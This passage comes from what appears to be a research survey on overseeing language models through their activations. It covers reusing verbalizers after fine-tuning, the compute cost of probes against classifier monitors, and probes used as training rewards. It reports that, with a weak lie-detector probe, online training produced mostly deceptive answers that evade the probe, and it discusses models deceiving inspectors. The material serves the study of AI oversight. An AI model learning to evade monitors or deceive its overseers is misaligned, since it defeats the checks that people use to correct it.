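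A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning did not change the activations. A shift of 1 means that it changed them about as much as activations typically differ between neutral prompts.

The NLAs for the three smaller models lost little or nothing. Llama's NLA got clearly worse, although it had started from a higher FVE and still did about as well as Qwen's NLA does on the original Qwen. Qwen's NLA showed no significant change on the three versions of Qwen trained on bad advice. But it was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly of code.

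Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring the shift before reusing an NLA, which only requires running both models on some prompts. The shift is a rough guide, since Gemma 3 27B had a fairly large one and lost very little. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee true descriptions, so an overseer would still have to test their claims on the new version. If the NLA fails, the developer has to train another. Because of the cost of training, Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried to improve only the two smallest NLAs.

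### What the readings cost

Using probes saves a lot of computation only if the model is already in use, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) assumes. An overseer that has to rerun the model must also count the computation for that run.

Probes also save time and memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares probes on a small Llama model with separate models that screen each prompt before Llama answers. One of the probes was more than twice as fast as the smallest screening model (780 million parameters) and needed a gigabyte less memory.

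The difference in computation between text classifiers and probes can decide whether a large service can afford monitoring. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for language models, reports that Anthropic's first system of text classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude. Anthropic says its newer system, which screens everything with a probe, adds roughly 1 per cent.

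Probes reduce compute mainly by replacing the small classifier used for initial screening. Before they used probes, Cunningham and colleagues ran a small text classifier on all traffic and a larger one on the 10 per cent that the small one flagged. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one. If running the large classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, this arrangement takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for over three quarters of that. A probe can do the initial screening with almost no extra compute. If it passes on 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the large classifier, the total is about 0.055 units, or an eighth as much, which matches the reported eightfold reduction.

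Kramár and colleagues estimate that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash costs about a fiftieth as much as using Flash alone. They say in one place that 8 per cent of prompts go to Flash and in another that about 3 per cent do, so the exact saving is uncertain but large either way.

Verbalizers need much more computation. Anthropic's NLA verbalizer is as large as the learner, so describing a single activation takes about as much computation as having the learner write 500 tokens. If the overseer describes ten activations from a 1,000-token answer, describing them takes about five times as much computation as writing the answer. But if a probe picks out only one answer in 1,000 for the verbalizer, the verbalizer adds only about half a per cent to the service's computation.

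Text monitors that reason about what they read also require significant computation. OpenAI notes this about its checks for signs of misalignment, which cover all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use outside the company. *Exstill* describes an OpenAI system called Safety Reasoner, which examines what smaller classifiers select for it. It sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, but they may then see a harmful answer before the system has judged it.

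### Using a reading as the reward

Christiano wanted the overseer's judgement to serve as the reward in training. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes this from inspecting the model and starting again if it has a problem. He credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with comparing such an inspection to a "mulligan", a golf term for a second try at a shot.

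Hubinger doubted that inspecting a finished model would expose one that was actively trying to deceive the inspector. He thought the overseer would have to check often enough to catch deception as soon as it appeared, or make the result of the check part of the training objective. Even with frequent checks, a developer that insists on a pass could lose its lead over competitors if training rarely produces a model that passes.

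In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a probe helps decide the reward. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app. The model was told in its instructions that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer says there was no incident.

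The probe read the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and learned from 5 per cent of the examples. For the rest, Cundy and Gleave simulated raters who prefer a lie unless the probe exposes it. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a share d of all lies, the average lie is worth

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d,

which is less than 1 whenever the probe catches more than a third of them. On average, then, honesty pays even with a mediocre probe. But this average can be misleading, because training may favour the lies that the probe misses.

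The results depended heavily on the probe's accuracy and on whether training was online, where the learner writes its own answers and receives a score for each, or offline, where it learns from a fixed set of answers.

| Training | Lies the probe caught when labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 95% | 8% |
| Online | 57% | 93% |
| Offline | 82% | 15% |

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a probe this way only if it catches more than 90 per cent of lies on relevant data. They found offline training safer, with deception consistently below 25 per cent for realistic probes. They also advise keeping the learner close to a trusted, honest model and having a separate monitor that plays no part in training. The developer keeps the learner close by subtracting a penalty from its reward, and this penalty grows as the learner's answers become less like the trusted model's.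 With a probe that caught about 70 per cent of lies, deception fell towards zero as they made the penalty stronger.

A developer may be tempted to set the probe too leniently, because someone has to review every false alarm. When the probe flagged 0.1 per cent of honest answers, it caught about 68 per cent of lies, and at 1 per cent it caught about 91 per cent. The 0.1 per cent setting performed worse in online training.

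These experiments used one dataset, simulated raters and models of at most 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave don't know whether the conditions would be enough for much larger models. They also note that developers of reasoning models use weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the original model, a trend that would remove one of the protections.

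*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce factual errors in Gemma 3 12B. One pair of probes finds claims in the model's answer that are probably false. The model then keeps, withdraws or corrects each claim, and another pair of probes scores what it writes. All the probes were trained on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web.

After training, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer errors by itself. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting them as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't improve merely by saying less. Gemini also graded the final results, so any consistent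 mistakes it makes would affect both the training and the test, although the researchers checked a number of its verdicts by hand.

The probes were far cheaper than Gemini, the judge they imitated. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini throughout. Using the probes to choose among 256 candidate corrections for each error also gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than asking Gemma itself to rate the candidates in words.

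In both studies, the probes read the activations of a fixed copy of the original model as it processed the answers, so training the learner couldn't change the activations used to reward a given answer. Prasad and colleagues also found that their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations, though they say this could change with more training.

A fixed copy achieves only part of what Christiano wanted. It contains only the information the learner had before this training began. If the learner discovers a new way to plagiarize novels during training, the copy can read the finished novel but lacks the information the learner had when writing it. The developer could update the copy periodically, but would then have to check that the probes still work on it.

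### Who is allowed to look

So far the overseer has mostly been the developer, which can read any part of the model. An outside evaluator depends on what the developer provides. This could be a probe's scores, the activations themselves, permission to run the evaluator's own tools on the developer's computers, or a copy of the weights.

Privacy is one objection to handing over activations. Anyone with the weights can recover the input text from the activations, so a log of activations from users' conversations needs as much protection as the conversations themselves. Deleting names from a transcript doesn't remove them from activations the model has already computed. A developer may also worry about trade secrets, since a large collection of activations could reveal something about the weights.

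An evaluator can avoid much of the privacy problem by using invented prompts. It can also read activations only at the tokens before the user's message, where they contain nothing the user wrote. To protect the weights, the developer can have the evaluator work on the developer's premises and take away only the results.

An evaluator who receives only a probe's scores has to trust that they came from the model the public uses and that the probe works. An evaluator who can run the model on the developer's computers can check both by rerunning some logged conversations and testing the probe on new examples. Such checks can change a result considerably, as Cooney and colleagues showed when they corrected the detection rate of a published lie detector. An outsider who can only exchange text with Claude cannot repeat Anthropic's readings of its activations.
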